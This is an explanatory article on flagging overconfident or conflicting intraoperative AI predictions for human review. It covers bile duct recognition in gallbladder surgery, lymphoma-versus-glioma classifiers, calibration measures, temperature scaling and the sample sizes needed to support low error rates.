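# Flagging extreme-confidence or conflicting AI predictions during surgery for human review

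## What AI predicts during surgery and why some predictions go to a surgeon

Intraoperative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in data from an operation in progress, such as camera video, tissue images or a blood-pressure trace, and produces a prediction while the surgical team can still act on it. Some of these predictions come just before an irreversible step. A surgeon cannot undo cutting the wrong duct, or removing brain tissue around a tumour that needed drugs instead of surgery. A flag is a signal that a clinician needs to judge a particular AI output before anyone acts on it, and a flagging layer is the software that picks out those outputs and sends them to a person. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of such a layer separately, often on recorded video or stored slides, so it matters whether a result comes from recorded data, simulation or live surgery.

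### What the systems predict, and which ones hospitals use

Much of the research uses video of keyhole surgery. Buchanan, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support*, reviewed 113 studies in general surgery and found five tasks: recognising the phase of the operation, identifying anatomy, detecting events such as bleeding, tracking instruments and scoring skill. Identifying anatomy was the most common, with 56 studies. Only 13 studies ran a model in real time, on one to 51 procedures each, and five of those hid the output from the operating surgeon for ethical reasons. Small training sets are part of the explanation. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) attributes the limited impact of surgical AI so far to models trained on only dozens of cases, although the largest training set in the Buchanan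 review held 700 videos. Anatomy recognition during live surgery is therefore still mainly at the research stage in 2026.

AI can also predict the type of tumour from a tissue sample. One method, stimulated Raman histology, uses a laser microscope to image fresh tissue without stains. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved an imager for this, and several American and European centres have reported using it during operations, though the AI models that label its images are less established in routine practice. *Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery* (Hou, Kondepudi and colleagues, 2026), a review with one author from the imager's manufacturer, describes a prospective trial in which a neural network sorted such images into 13 common diagnoses with 93.1% accuracy, in about two minutes compared with 20 for standard pathology. Another system, Sturgeon, identifies brain tumour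 types during surgery by rapid DNA sequencing and agrees with the laboratory reference more than 95% of the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*.

The most visible commercial products predict the position of an instrument or a tunnel in bone. Medtronic (2026) announced FDA clearance for a notification that appears when selected instruments leave the camera's view during robotic surgery. Bariatric News' *Moon Surgical receives FDA clearance for ScoPilot AI app* describes software that makes the camera follow an instrument. Becker's Spine Review's *FDA clears Smith+Nephew’s AI-powered arthroscopy platform* reported a navigation system for knee ligament surgery that lays a three-dimensional model of the joint over live video, with a limited launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. Clearance does not prove that a product is harmless, and the FDA has received reports of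 injuries in operations that used AI-assisted navigation. Automatic instrument counting, meant to stop teams leaving tools inside patients, is less advanced. Ahmed, Othman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery*, cite a model that reached 99.4% precision on 11 instruments but had not yet been tried in human surgery.

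The Hypotension Prediction Index, an algorithm available on commercial monitors, analyses the arterial pressure wave and warns anaesthetists of low blood pressure a few minutes ahead. Ahmed and colleagues summarise a single-centre randomised trial of 60 patients that used a measure combining the depth and duration of low pressure. The median score was 0.10 with an early-warning system and 0.44 with standard care. In *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, Rohatgi and Mathur (2026) write that such warnings have not yet been shown to improve patients' eventual outcomes.

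### Clipping the right duct

Gallbladder removal shows why a wrong prediction about anatomy matters. The cystic duct joins the gallbladder to the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. To take out the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The classic serious error is to cut the common bile duct after mistaking it for the cystic duct.

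*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that traced 97% of them mainly to a visual illusion, in which the surgeon dissected competently but misperceived the anatomy. Inflammation, scarring, bleeding and pulling hard on the gallbladder make the illusion more likely. Major bile duct injury occurs in roughly 0.15 to 0.36% of operations and can lead to sepsis, narrowed ducts and repeated procedures.

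The critical view of safety (CVS) is the standard defence. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should establish three conditions:

- The hepatocystic triangle, the space between the gallbladder's duct, the main duct from the liver and the liver's underside, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the cystic plate, the part of the liver bed to which it was attached.
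- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

Surgeons often fail to achieve the CVS. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) gives this as the reason for building a system that assesses the CVS in real time. Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports in detail, and SurgSmart was the only system with evidence from after deployment. They report that quality scores improved for 15 of 18 surgeons after three hospitals adopted it, but there was no comparison group. Twenty-four of the reports went no further than offline or internal testing, and none of the 39 showed fewer bile duct injuries.

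The main error to guard against here is a false confirmation, in which the system reports that a condition is met when the reference standard shows it is not. Headline figures are a poor guide to how often this happens. In one live study of 40 planned operations, a model recognised 33 of the 34 cases in which surgeons reported a complete view and all six in which they did not. With only six such cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the second result extends down to about 54%. A separate model, tested on short recorded clips, detected the common bile duct with 94% accuracy but wrongly reported it in 25 of the 31 clips where it was absent. Almost every clip contained the duct, so the model scored well by nearly always reporting it.

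Cosma and colleagues conclude that surgeons should never treat a positive output as permission to cut, partly because a camera cannot show a duct hidden under inflamed tissue. They also warn against "green-light" language on the display. A registered trial listed on Syfrah uses a display close to what they warn against. Its surgeons see a green overlay on tissue the model rates safe to dissect, a red overlay on tissue it rates unsafe, and text on the three CVS conditions. The surgeons can switch the models off at any point.

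### Stopping or continuing in the brain

In brain surgery, the irreversible step may depend on a diagnosis the team does not yet have. The surgeon removes a small sample for frozen section, a rapid microscopic examination done while the operation continues. Staff freeze the sample, slice it thinly and stain it, and a pathologist reads the slide. Freezing distorts the cells somewhat. Pesheva reports in *AI Distinguishes Glioblastoma From Look-Alike Cancers During Surgery* that the process takes about 15 minutes and that roughly one diagnosis in 20 changes when pathologists examine the tissue more thoroughly over the following days. Waiting times vary, and a one-year study at New York University cited by Hou and colleagues found a median wait of 31 minutes.

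Glioblastoma and primary central nervous system lymphoma look alike under the microscope but call for opposite decisions during surgery. Glioblastoma, the most common aggressive brain tumour, arises from brain cells, and the surgeon usually tries to remove as much of it as is safe. The 2026 update *Neurooncology* cites growing evidence that more extensive removal of primary brain tumours may be associated with longer survival. Primary central nervous system lymphoma arises from immune cells and responds to drugs. *A Survey of Radiomics in Precision Diagnosis and Treatment of Adult Gliomas* gives chemotherapy based on high-dose methotrexate as the preferred treatment and describes surgery as generally unnecessary. The surgeon therefore usually stops once the diagnosis is lymphoma. Mistaking lymphoma for glioblastoma leads the surgeon to remove brain tissue needlessly, while the reverse error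 leaves behind tumour that should have been removed.

*A multicenter proof-of-concept study on deep learning-based intraoperative discrimination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes LGNet, a model trained to distinguish lymphoma from glioma, the family that includes glioblastoma, on frozen-section slides. On stored slides from 686 patients at outside hospitals, LGNet mislabelled about one in nine cases of each type (eight of 71 lymphomas and 70 of 615 gliomas). Because gliomas were so much more common, 70 of the 133 slides it labelled lymphoma were in fact gliomas, so a surgeon who stopped because of that label alone would have been wrong more than half the time.

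### Probability, odds and confidence

Models like these produce a number before they produce a label. Confidence is the probability a model attaches to its own output, and it may or may not match how often the output is right. Odds restate a probability *p* as *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. For a model that estimates the probability of lymphoma, the three scales line up like this:

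| Probability of lymphoma | Odds | Log-odds (natural log) | Lymphomas among 1,000 such samples, if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 900 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 990 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.9 | 999 |

Odds are useful for comparing extreme predictions, whose probabilities are close together. An increase from 0.99 to 0.999 implies an expected error rate one-tenth as high.

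A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a model assigns a 0.99 probability of lymphoma to each of 1,000 samples, but only 950 turn out to be lymphoma. The surgeon would then see 50 errors instead of the 10 expected at that probability.

An extreme-confidence output is one whose probability lies beyond a preset limit near 0 or 1, and "high-odds" means the upper end of that range. The term can be confusing because people also use it for a high predicted risk of harm. A 0.8 probability that blood pressure will fall within minutes is a high risk, and the anaesthetist should prepare to treat it. A 0.99 probability that the triangle is clear of fat is high confidence in a classification, and it sounds reassuring. The danger can also be great when confidence is low, as it would be if a model gave a 0.3 probability that the structure between the jaws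 of the clip applier was the common bile duct. The threshold for a risk alarm should therefore depend on how bad the harm would be, while the limit for extreme confidence depends on how reliable the model is near 0 and 1.

### Three reasons to flag

The most familiar reason to send a prediction to a surgeon is that it is uncertain. The model's probability may be near the middle of its range, or the sample may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. PICTURE, a Harvard-led system for telling glioblastoma from lymphoma, has a detector for out-of-distribution samples. Pesheva reports that, in tests on slides from five hospitals, PICTURE flagged tumour types for human review if they were absent from its training data. There are more than 100 kinds of brain and spinal tumour, and without such a detector, a model with only two labels has to assign one of those labels to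 every tumour.

An extremely confident prediction seems to justify a quick extra check before an irreversible step, but little more at other times. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its most confident outputs are the least likely to be wrong, so flagging them all would interrupt surgeons mostly over correct answers. But Cosma and colleagues found that gallbladder studies rarely reported calibration, so this condition often goes unchecked. A model whose only labels are lymphoma and glioma can also give lymphoma a probability of 0.99 when the tissue is neither. People rely on confident outputs, a form of automation bias, so a wrong overlay that looks certain can reinforce the visual illusion that causes bile duct injuries.

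The remaining reason to send a prediction to a surgeon is a conflict, which can occur whatever the model's confidence. A conflict is a disagreement between an AI output and another source of guidance, such as a scan, a pathologist or the surgeon's own eyes, that would change the next surgical action. In the LGNet study, all eight pathologists correctly read 54 of the 78 slides that the model misclassified, so comparing the model with any one of them would have exposed at least those 54 errors. However, a disagreement does not show which side is right, so it is a reason to look again rather than to accept either side automatically. In the first outside cohort, the same pathologists working alone recognised between 43% and 73% of the lymphomas, while LGNet recognised 86%.

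### From tissue sample to decision

Suppose a patient's scan suggests glioblastoma. The surgeon sends a sample, staff prepare a frozen section, and a scanner digitizes the slide. LGNet's software divides the image into square windows, takes two random tiles from each, and computes a probability of lymphoma for every tile. It averages these probabilities into one figure for the slide, then averages the slide figures from five separately trained networks. The final result might be a 0.99 probability of lymphoma.

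Zhang and colleagues built and tested everything up to that point. A flagging layer would then compare 0.99 with the preset limit and the label "lymphoma" with the scan report, and both checks would raise a flag. The pathologist would receive the slide, the probability and the reason for the flag, while the surgeon would see that a review is under way and pause the resection. If the pathologist agrees on lymphoma, the surgeon ends the resection. If the slide shows glioblastoma, the surgeon continues, and if it remains unclear, the surgeon can take another sample. The pathologist should see the tiles as well as the average, because a slide score of 0.6 can come from tissue that looks doubtful everywhere or from a sample in which some areas look like lymphoma and others like glioma.

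This review takes place during a wait that the team already expects. Other operations have no such wait. Rohatgi and Mathur, writing from clinical experience, call human oversight particularly hard in the operating room because judging an AI output takes minutes away from treating the patient. After a blood-pressure warning, the team has only a few minutes. In gallbladder surgery, only seconds may pass between a satisfactory view and the first clip unless the surgeon chooses to pause.

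The surgeon's hands are busy and must stay sterile, which rules out ordinary keyboards and touchscreens. Yet most of the live systems that Buchanan and colleagues reviewed showed their output on a side monitor, and many had to be switched on by hand, though one team used voice activation. Any flag must also arrive in time, because even an accurate one may not protect the patient once the surgeon has begun to cut.

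## Calibrating the probabilities and checking the extreme ones

A preset limit on a model's probability is useful only if that probability matches how often the model is right, and raw scores often don't. Several programs classify brain tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks that differs between tumour types, and their scores are on different scales. In *Diagnostic evaluation of long-read nanopore sequencing for pediatric CNS tumors*, Ferreyra Vega, Kwan and colleagues (2026) ran several of these programs on stored frozen samples from children. They accepted MNP-Flex results with a score of 0.30 or more. For Sturgeon, they treated scores below 0.80 as inconclusive and required 0.95 for high confidence. A score of 0.6 was therefore acceptable from MNP-Flex but inconclusive from Sturgeon, and they warn against comparing the thresholds directly.

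The formula that calibrates a model's scores is usually simple, and most of the effort goes into finding suitable patients on whom to fit and test it.

### Separate patients for training, fitting and testing

Developers train the model on some patients, fit the correction on others, and test the corrected probabilities on patients set aside until the end. The training patients are unsuitable for fitting the correction because a large network can learn to classify almost all of them correctly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that further training then reduces the error measure mainly by raising the network's confidence. A predicted probability of 0.99 will therefore look justified on the training patients whether or not it holds for new ones.

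Developers also need to split the data by patient, not by video frame. Neighbouring frames of one operation look almost the same, so a random split of frames lets the model memorise patients who also appear in the test set. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a model that outlines instruments in recordings of bowel operations. When frames from every patient were mixed across the training and test sets, the model's outlines scored 0.74 for overlap with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 on unseen data.

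The 92 experts who worked with Reinke and colleagues recommend using the test set only once and disclosing every time anyone opened it. Of the surgical AI papers the team screened from a leading 2023 conference, 47% clearly reported an untouched test set. Of the 2025 papers, 74% were unclear about whether the test set was untouched.

The last stage is to test the correction, unchanged, at other hospitals. Guo and colleagues assume that the patients used for fitting and testing come from the same population. That assumption can fail at a new hospital that uses a different camera, slide scanner or staining method, or sees a different proportion of lymphomas. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. If the correction fails at the new hospital, the hospital can fit another on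 its own cases, but it then needs more local patients to test it.

Checking difficult conditions separately also helps. Reinke and colleagues analyzed seven programs for outlining instruments and found that the typical overlap score fell by 0.34 in frames where instruments crossed, a drop hidden by the overall average. Similarly, a gallbladder model could be well calibrated overall but badly overconfident in inflamed or bleeding tissue.

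### Measuring calibration

Analysts usually start with a reliability diagram. They sort the test outputs into bins by stated probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot each bin's mean stated probability against the share of its cases in which the condition was present. A calibrated model's points fall on the diagonal. At the upper end, points below the diagonal mean that the model is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so it needs a histogram beside it to distinguish a bin with five cases from a more reliable one with 5,000.

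Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which is not about surgery, gives the version for yes-or-no outputs with ten bins of equal width:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

Here *n* is the number of cases, nₖ the number in bin *k*, p̄ₖ their mean stated probability and ȳₖ the observed share of positives. Each bin's gap counts in proportion to its number of cases. Many papers instead calculate ECE from the model's confidence in whichever label it chose. For a model that tells lymphoma from glioma, this puts a 0.98 probability of lymphoma in the same bin as a 0.02 probability, since 0.02 for lymphoma is 0.98 for glioma. Keeping the two ends separate is better because errors at each end lead to opposite surgical mistakes.

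The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each predicted probability pᵢ and its reference label yᵢ, which is 1 or 0:

Brier = (1 / n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A wrong answer given with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.98 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 0.6 adds 0.36. The score reflects more than calibration, however. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police crash reports, sets out the standard way to split it:

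Brier ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the observed frequencies in the bins differ from the overall frequency, which shows whether the model separates cases. Uncertainty depends only on how common the condition is.

One number is not enough to judge a program's probabilities. About 10.3% of the slides in LGNet's outside test were lymphoma. A useless program that gave every one of those slides a 10.3% probability of lymphoma would have an ECE of almost zero. Its Brier score would be about 0.093, which looks good only because lymphoma was uncommon.

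### Temperature scaling

The simplest widely used correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks. It divides the model's log-odds by a single number, the temperature *T*, before converting them back into a probability. Developers choose the *T* that makes the correct labels in the fitting set most probable. A *T* above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1.

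The 0.99 probability of lymphoma from the earlier example corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. If *T* is 2, the corrected log-odds are 2.3, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−2.3), or about 0.91. The odds fall from 99:1 to about 10:1. The label is still lymphoma, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the log-odds.

A hospital therefore has to settle the correction before it chooses the limit. With *T* = 2, an output needs a raw probability of about 0.9999 to reach a corrected 0.99. If the hospital set the limit on the raw scores and then updated the temperature, it would unintentionally change which outputs counted as extreme.

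Guo and colleagues tested the method on photographs and text. In one network trained to sort pictures into 100 categories, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters raised ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the data used to fit it. This is a good reason to prefer a simple correction in surgery, where the fitting set is often tiny. The median dataset in Reinke and colleagues' 2023 sample had ten validation videos. If a model leans consistently towards one label, Platt scaling may do better. It multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can shift all the probabilities in one direction as well as stretch or compress them.

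Models can also be underconfident. *EV9V* (2026) tested programs that identify the view in recorded heart ultrasound videos. One program had a mean confidence of 0.90 but was right 94% of the time, and its fitted temperature was 0.72. Two others had mean confidences of about 0.97 and 0.95, accuracies of about 94%, and fitted temperatures above 1. After correction, all three had an ECE between 1.6% and 2.6%, and one got slightly worse on a related measure. These average errors are larger than the 1% error rate that a probability of 0.99 implies.

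Temperature scaling also leaves the order of two-label outputs unchanged. If a rare tumour that is neither lymphoma nor glioma scores higher than most real lymphomas, it will still score higher after the correction.

### Label smoothing and ensembles

Developers can also try to limit overconfidence while they train the model. In ordinary training the target is exactly 1 or 0, which rewards ever more extreme outputs. Label smoothing replaces these targets with less extreme ones. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes how SDS-HD, a German team in that competition, based its smoothed targets on three experts' votes on gallbladder surgery video. The target was 0.15 if no expert thought a safety condition was met, about 0.40 if one did, about 0.65 if two did and 0.90 if all three did. The model therefore learned to give middling probabilities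 where the experts disagreed.

Label smoothing can lower a model's confidence on average and still make it harder to tell right from wrong among its most confident answers. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) examined models that answer only the cases they are most confident about. On a large set of everyday photographs, with errors limited to 1%, every smoothed model had coverage close to zero, meaning it could answer almost none of the cases within that limit. Developers who use smoothing should therefore check the most confident answers separately afterward.

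An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, as LGNet does with five networks. Suppose four networks give lymphoma a probability of 0.99 and the fifth gives 0.40. The average is 0.87, well below a 0.99 limit, and the disagreement is a useful warning. But networks trained on the same slides can all make the same mistake. Averaging also pulls probabilities towards the middle, so developers should fit the temperature to the averaged output and not only to each network.

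### What an average hides at the extreme end

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be poorly calibrated on the outputs that a flagging layer treats as extreme. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs on test patients and gives 400 of them a probability of 0.99. If that probability were correct, about four of the 400 would be wrong. If 28 are wrong, accuracy in that group is 372 / 400, or 0.93, and the model makes seven times as many errors as it should. Yet the group adds only 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.0024 to the ECE, because it holds 4% of the outputs and the gap between its probability and its accuracy is 0.06. The Brier score is even less sensitive, because its reliability part squares the gap. Correcting all 400 probabilities to 0.93 would improve it by only 0.00014.

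Wide bins can hide the problem completely. Suppose the same model also gives 1,200 outputs a probability of 0.92, and 94% of those are right. With ten equal bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0:

| Outputs in the bin | Stated probability | Number right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.99 | 372 | 0.93 |
| 1,200 | 0.92 | 1,128 | 0.94 |
| All 1,600 | 0.9375 (mean) | 1,500 | 0.9375 |

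The mild underconfidence of the larger group cancels the overconfidence of the smaller one, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. It would also miss this overconfidence unless the bins were narrower.

Reporting the extreme outputs directly is safer. For each preset limit, developers can give the number of outputs beyond it, the number that were wrong and a confidence interval for the error rate. In the example, 28 errors in 400 independent cases give an interval of roughly 5 to 10%, which rules out the claimed 1%. Developers need to count outputs beyond the lower preset limit separately, because a model can be reliable near 1 but unreliable near 0.

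### How many cases an extreme claim needs

A short run of correct answers is weak evidence for a very low error rate. If a model's true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting *n* independent cases right in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*. To support an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, that chance has to be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 cases without an error. One error raises the requirement to 473, and supporting an error rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free cases. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to gallbladder video with looser targets. At 90% confidence, it requires at least 22 cases to support an error rate of 10% and 45 to support 5%.

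All 299 cases must have outputs beyond the limit. If only 4% of outputs are that extreme, as in the example above, a team needs about 7,500 test cases to collect them. Even if all 133 of LGNet's lymphoma labels had been right, they would have supported only the claim that the error rate was below about 2.2%. The team must also choose the limit before looking at the test results, since it could otherwise move the limit until no errors fell beyond it.

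Labeling many video frames from each operation adds few independent cases toward the 299. All the frames from one patient show the same anatomy through the same camera, so a model that mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct in one frame will probably do so in the rest. If experts label 18 frames from each of 17 operations, the team has 306 frames but only about 17 independent cases. Even if the model makes no errors, these cases support only an error rate below about 16%.

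Reinke and colleagues measured how much this matters by calculating confidence intervals in two ways. They resampled all frames as if they were independent, then compared the results with resampling whole videos first and frames within them second. Resampling videos first gave intervals 2.1 to 2.3 times as wide for outlining instruments in ten videos, and 7 to 13 times as wide for recognising surgical actions in 45 videos. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases, so a sevenfold difference means that roughly 50 frames carried as much information as one independent case.

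The simplest solution is to count one output per operation, such as the probability when the surgeon is about to apply the first clip. For tissue samples, the unit should be the patient, not the image tile.

### The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge

The largest public comparison of calibration in surgical video is the competition that SDS-HD entered. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) ran it in 2024, using 1,000 recorded gallbladder operations from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Alapatt and colleagues report that each video covered the 90 seconds before the surgeon clipped the cystic duct or artery. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated the three CVS conditions in each video, on one frame every five seconds. The organisers gave the teams 700 videos for training and kept 300 for the test. Thirteen teams submitted models, which could use only the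 current and earlier frames, as in live surgery.

The organisers excluded operations where the surgeon changed strategy because conditions were unsafe, for example by converting to open surgery. They also required a clear view throughout the 90 seconds. The test therefore lacks many of the difficult cases where a flag might matter most.

One part of the competition scored how well models identified each condition according to the majority of experts. Another scored their probabilities against a target that included the experts' doubts. Each expert gave a confidence between 0 and 1 for the whole video, and the organisers combined the votes *l* (1 for met, 0 for not met) with the confidences *c*:

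target = (1 / 3) × Σᵢ [0.5 + (lᵢ − 0.5) × cᵢ]

Suppose three experts vote 1, 1 and 0, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. They contribute 0.95, 0.80 and 0.25, so the target is the mean, 0.67, which happens to equal the share of positive votes. If all three vote yes with a confidence of only 0.3, the target is 0.65, even though the share of positive votes is 1.

The organisers calculated the Brier score against this target instead of a yes-or-no label. The best team, the Israeli company Theator, scored 0.022, which was 82% lower than the 0.124 scored by the baseline, an existing model. Of the 13 teams, 12 beat the baseline. The teams' rankings on recognition and calibration were not closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would mean the same order on both.

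| Team | Recognition score (higher is better) | Rank | Brier score (lower is better) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 69.1 | 1 | 0.058 | 9 |
| Theator | 68.9 | 2 | 0.022 | 1 |
| SDS-HD | 68.8 | 3 | 0.024 | 3 |
| Baseline | 59.1 | – | 0.124 | – |
| Transformers | 20.0 | 11 | 0.038 | 5 |
| CVS HUST | 16.0 | 12 | 0.043 | 6 |

The recognition score is mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks frames that meet a condition above frames that do not. Random ranking would score about 17, because each condition was met in about 17% of frames on average. CVS HUST therefore did no better than chance at recognition, yet it had a better Brier score than Farm, the most accurate team.

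The target helps explain this odd result. Experts' mean confidence on the test videos was 0.58, and if all three voted no with that confidence, the target was 0.21. Because most frames did not meet the conditions, a model could do well by giving nearly every frame a probability of about 0.2, even if it could not tell a safe view from an unsafe one. A model that correctly gave one of these frames 0.02 would have a squared error of 0.036, more than Theator's average. The 82% fall may therefore partly reflect teams learning how hesitant the experts were.

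The competition is also weak evidence about which methods improve calibration, because the teams differed in many ways at once. The seven best-calibrated teams all trained their models on some additional task, such as outlining anatomy or predicting the experts' confidence. Alapatt and colleagues count only one ensemble among the five best-calibrated entries, although they describe SDS-HD as also combining five models. The one team they describe as using temperature scaling finished eighth.

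The results show very little about extreme outputs. A target of 0.99 requires all three experts to vote yes with a mean confidence of 0.98, far above what they usually reported, so a model that matched the target perfectly would rarely give a probability that high. The Brier score also does not show how often a model was wrong when it gave such a high probability.

SAGES describes this part of the competition as a test of whether models represent how subjective the assessment is and how difficult the videos are to annotate. Experts often disagree. Xiang and colleagues found that one of the three experts had accepted 135 of the 495 training videos that the majority judged insufficient. False confirmations tend to concentrate in these disputed cases. The videos stop at the first clip and the target contains no information about what happened to the patient, so a target of 0.67 does not mean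 that 67% of such operations are safe or that 33% end in injury. Major bile duct injury is also so rare that 1,000 typical cases would include only two to four, far too few to calibrate a model against.

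## Flagging predictions made with extreme confidence

One objection to reviewing a model's most confident predictions is that, if its probabilities are calibrated, these predictions are the least likely to be wrong. A pathologist who checks 1,000 lymphoma labels with a stated probability of 0.998 should find about two mistakes, compared with about 300 in 1,000 labels at 0.7. A hospital with few pathologist hours would seem to do better by reviewing the doubtful cases.

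The objection is right about where errors are most common, but it doesn't account for how serious each error is. It also depends on the stated probability being accurate.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, exceeds the cost of checking:

(1 − p) × H > C

Here *p* is the calibrated probability that the output is right, *H* is the harm if someone acts on a wrong output, and *C* is the cost of the review, including any delay. Suppose that removing brain tissue needlessly is 1,000 times as costly as asking a pathologist to look at the slide again. At a probability of 0.998, the expected harm is 0.002 × 1,000, or 2, so the check saves twice what it costs. The break-even probability is 1 − C / H:

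| Harm of one error, in units of one check | Check outputs with a probability below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 |

The formula assumes a reviewer who catches every error and never overturns a correct output. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the check at 0.998 prevents an expected harm of 1, which equals the burden of the check, so the hospital gains nothing. Wrong reversals can be just as damaging, because nearly all the outputs at this level are correct. If a reviewer wrongly overturned one correct output in 1,000, and each reversal did as much damage as a model error, the added expected harm would be about 1, enough to cancel the net benefit of an otherwise perfect review.

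*H* should also include only the errors that someone would act on. A surgeon is unlikely to stop a resection because a model gives lymphoma a probability of 0.6, but might stop at 0.99. A wrong output at 0.6 therefore does little damage. Confident outputs are wrong less often, but their errors are more likely to affect the patient, which is the best answer to the objection.

The stated probability is a poor estimate of the error rate unless the team has tested it beyond the limit. In the earlier example, 7% of the outputs at 0.99 were wrong. If one error is as bad as 1,000 checks, the average benefit of checking such an output is 70 times the burden, rather than the 10 times that the stated probability implies. To drop the check safely, the team would have to show an error rate below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 error-free cases beyond the limit, about ten times the number of videos in the SAGES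 test set.

### How a model becomes certain and wrong

A classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between its labels, which is different from how closely the input resembles the training data. In the simplest two-label model, the log-odds grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary. A rare tumour can lie far on the lymphoma side, where the developers had no training slides, and still receive a 0.99 probability of being lymphoma.

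Poor samples cause a similar problem. Sturgeon, the DNA methylation program, was trained on samples containing 40 to 85% tumour cells. In *Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery*, Vermeulen, Pagès-Gallego and colleagues (2023) mixed simulated DNA from normal tissue into simulated tumour samples. When tumour made up less than half of the mixture, Sturgeon labelled it as normal tissue more often, and further sequencing did not fix this. A confident "normal" result may therefore mean only that the surgeon's sample contained too little tumour. Vermeulen and colleagues counted such results as unclear.

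A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. In gallbladder surgery, the clip applier usually appears once the surgeon is satisfied with the view. A model trained on such video could associate the instrument with a complete critical view of safety (CVS). Its confidence would then peak just before the first clip, whatever the anatomy looked like.

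In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested for shortcuts in models that answer questions about medical images outside surgery. They replaced the image with a black one and left the question unchanged. A model that relies on the image should lose confidence as it loses accuracy. Even with the original images, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. One untreated model answered 70.5%, 45.5% and 23.8% of questions correctly on three sets of increasing difficulty, while its calibration error rose from 0.15 to 0.45 and then 0.66. These figures are consistent with an average confidence of 0.85 to 0.9 on all three sets. Developers of surgical models could run a similar test by masking the hepatocystic triangle in recorded video and checking that the predicted probability of a complete view falls.

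### When the disease is rarer than in the training data

Developers often balance their training data to include enough examples of rare diseases. Vermeulen and colleagues did this for Sturgeon by simulating extra samples of the smaller classes until all 91 classes were equally represented. Balancing helps a model recognise rare tumours, but it also builds in the assumption that an unexamined sample is as likely to come from a rare tumour as from a common one.

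Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds after seeing the slide = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose developers train a model on data in which half the tumours are lymphoma, and it gives a new slide a 0.99 probability of lymphoma. The odds of lymphoma were 1 to 1 before the slide and 99 to 1 after it, so the likelihood ratio is 99, meaning that such a slide is 99 times as probable if the tumour is lymphoma as it is if the tumour is something else. If only 5% of the tumours at the hospital are lymphoma, the odds are 1 to 19 before the slide and 99 to 19, or about 5.2 to 1, after it. The probability of lymphoma is then 5.2 / 6.2, or about 0.84, so about one in six such labels is wrong, rather than one in 100.

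On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 2.9 from 4.6, leaving 1.7. For a lymphoma label to have a corrected probability of 0.99 at this hospital, the model's original probability would have to be about 0.9995. Conversely, a 0.99 probability that the tumour is not lymphoma rises to about 0.9995 after correction. A single limit on the uncorrected scores would therefore be too lenient for the rare disease and too strict for the common one.

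The calculation works only if the likelihood ratio is the same at the new hospital. Lymphomas and other tumours there must each look as they did in the training data, but a different scanner or staining method could change their appearance. The 5% must also be the share of lymphomas among patients whose slides reach the model. If surgeons use the model only when a scan already suggests lymphoma, the true share may be much higher, and a correction based on all brain tumours would make the model's probabilities for lymphoma too low.

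### Detectors for confident mistakes

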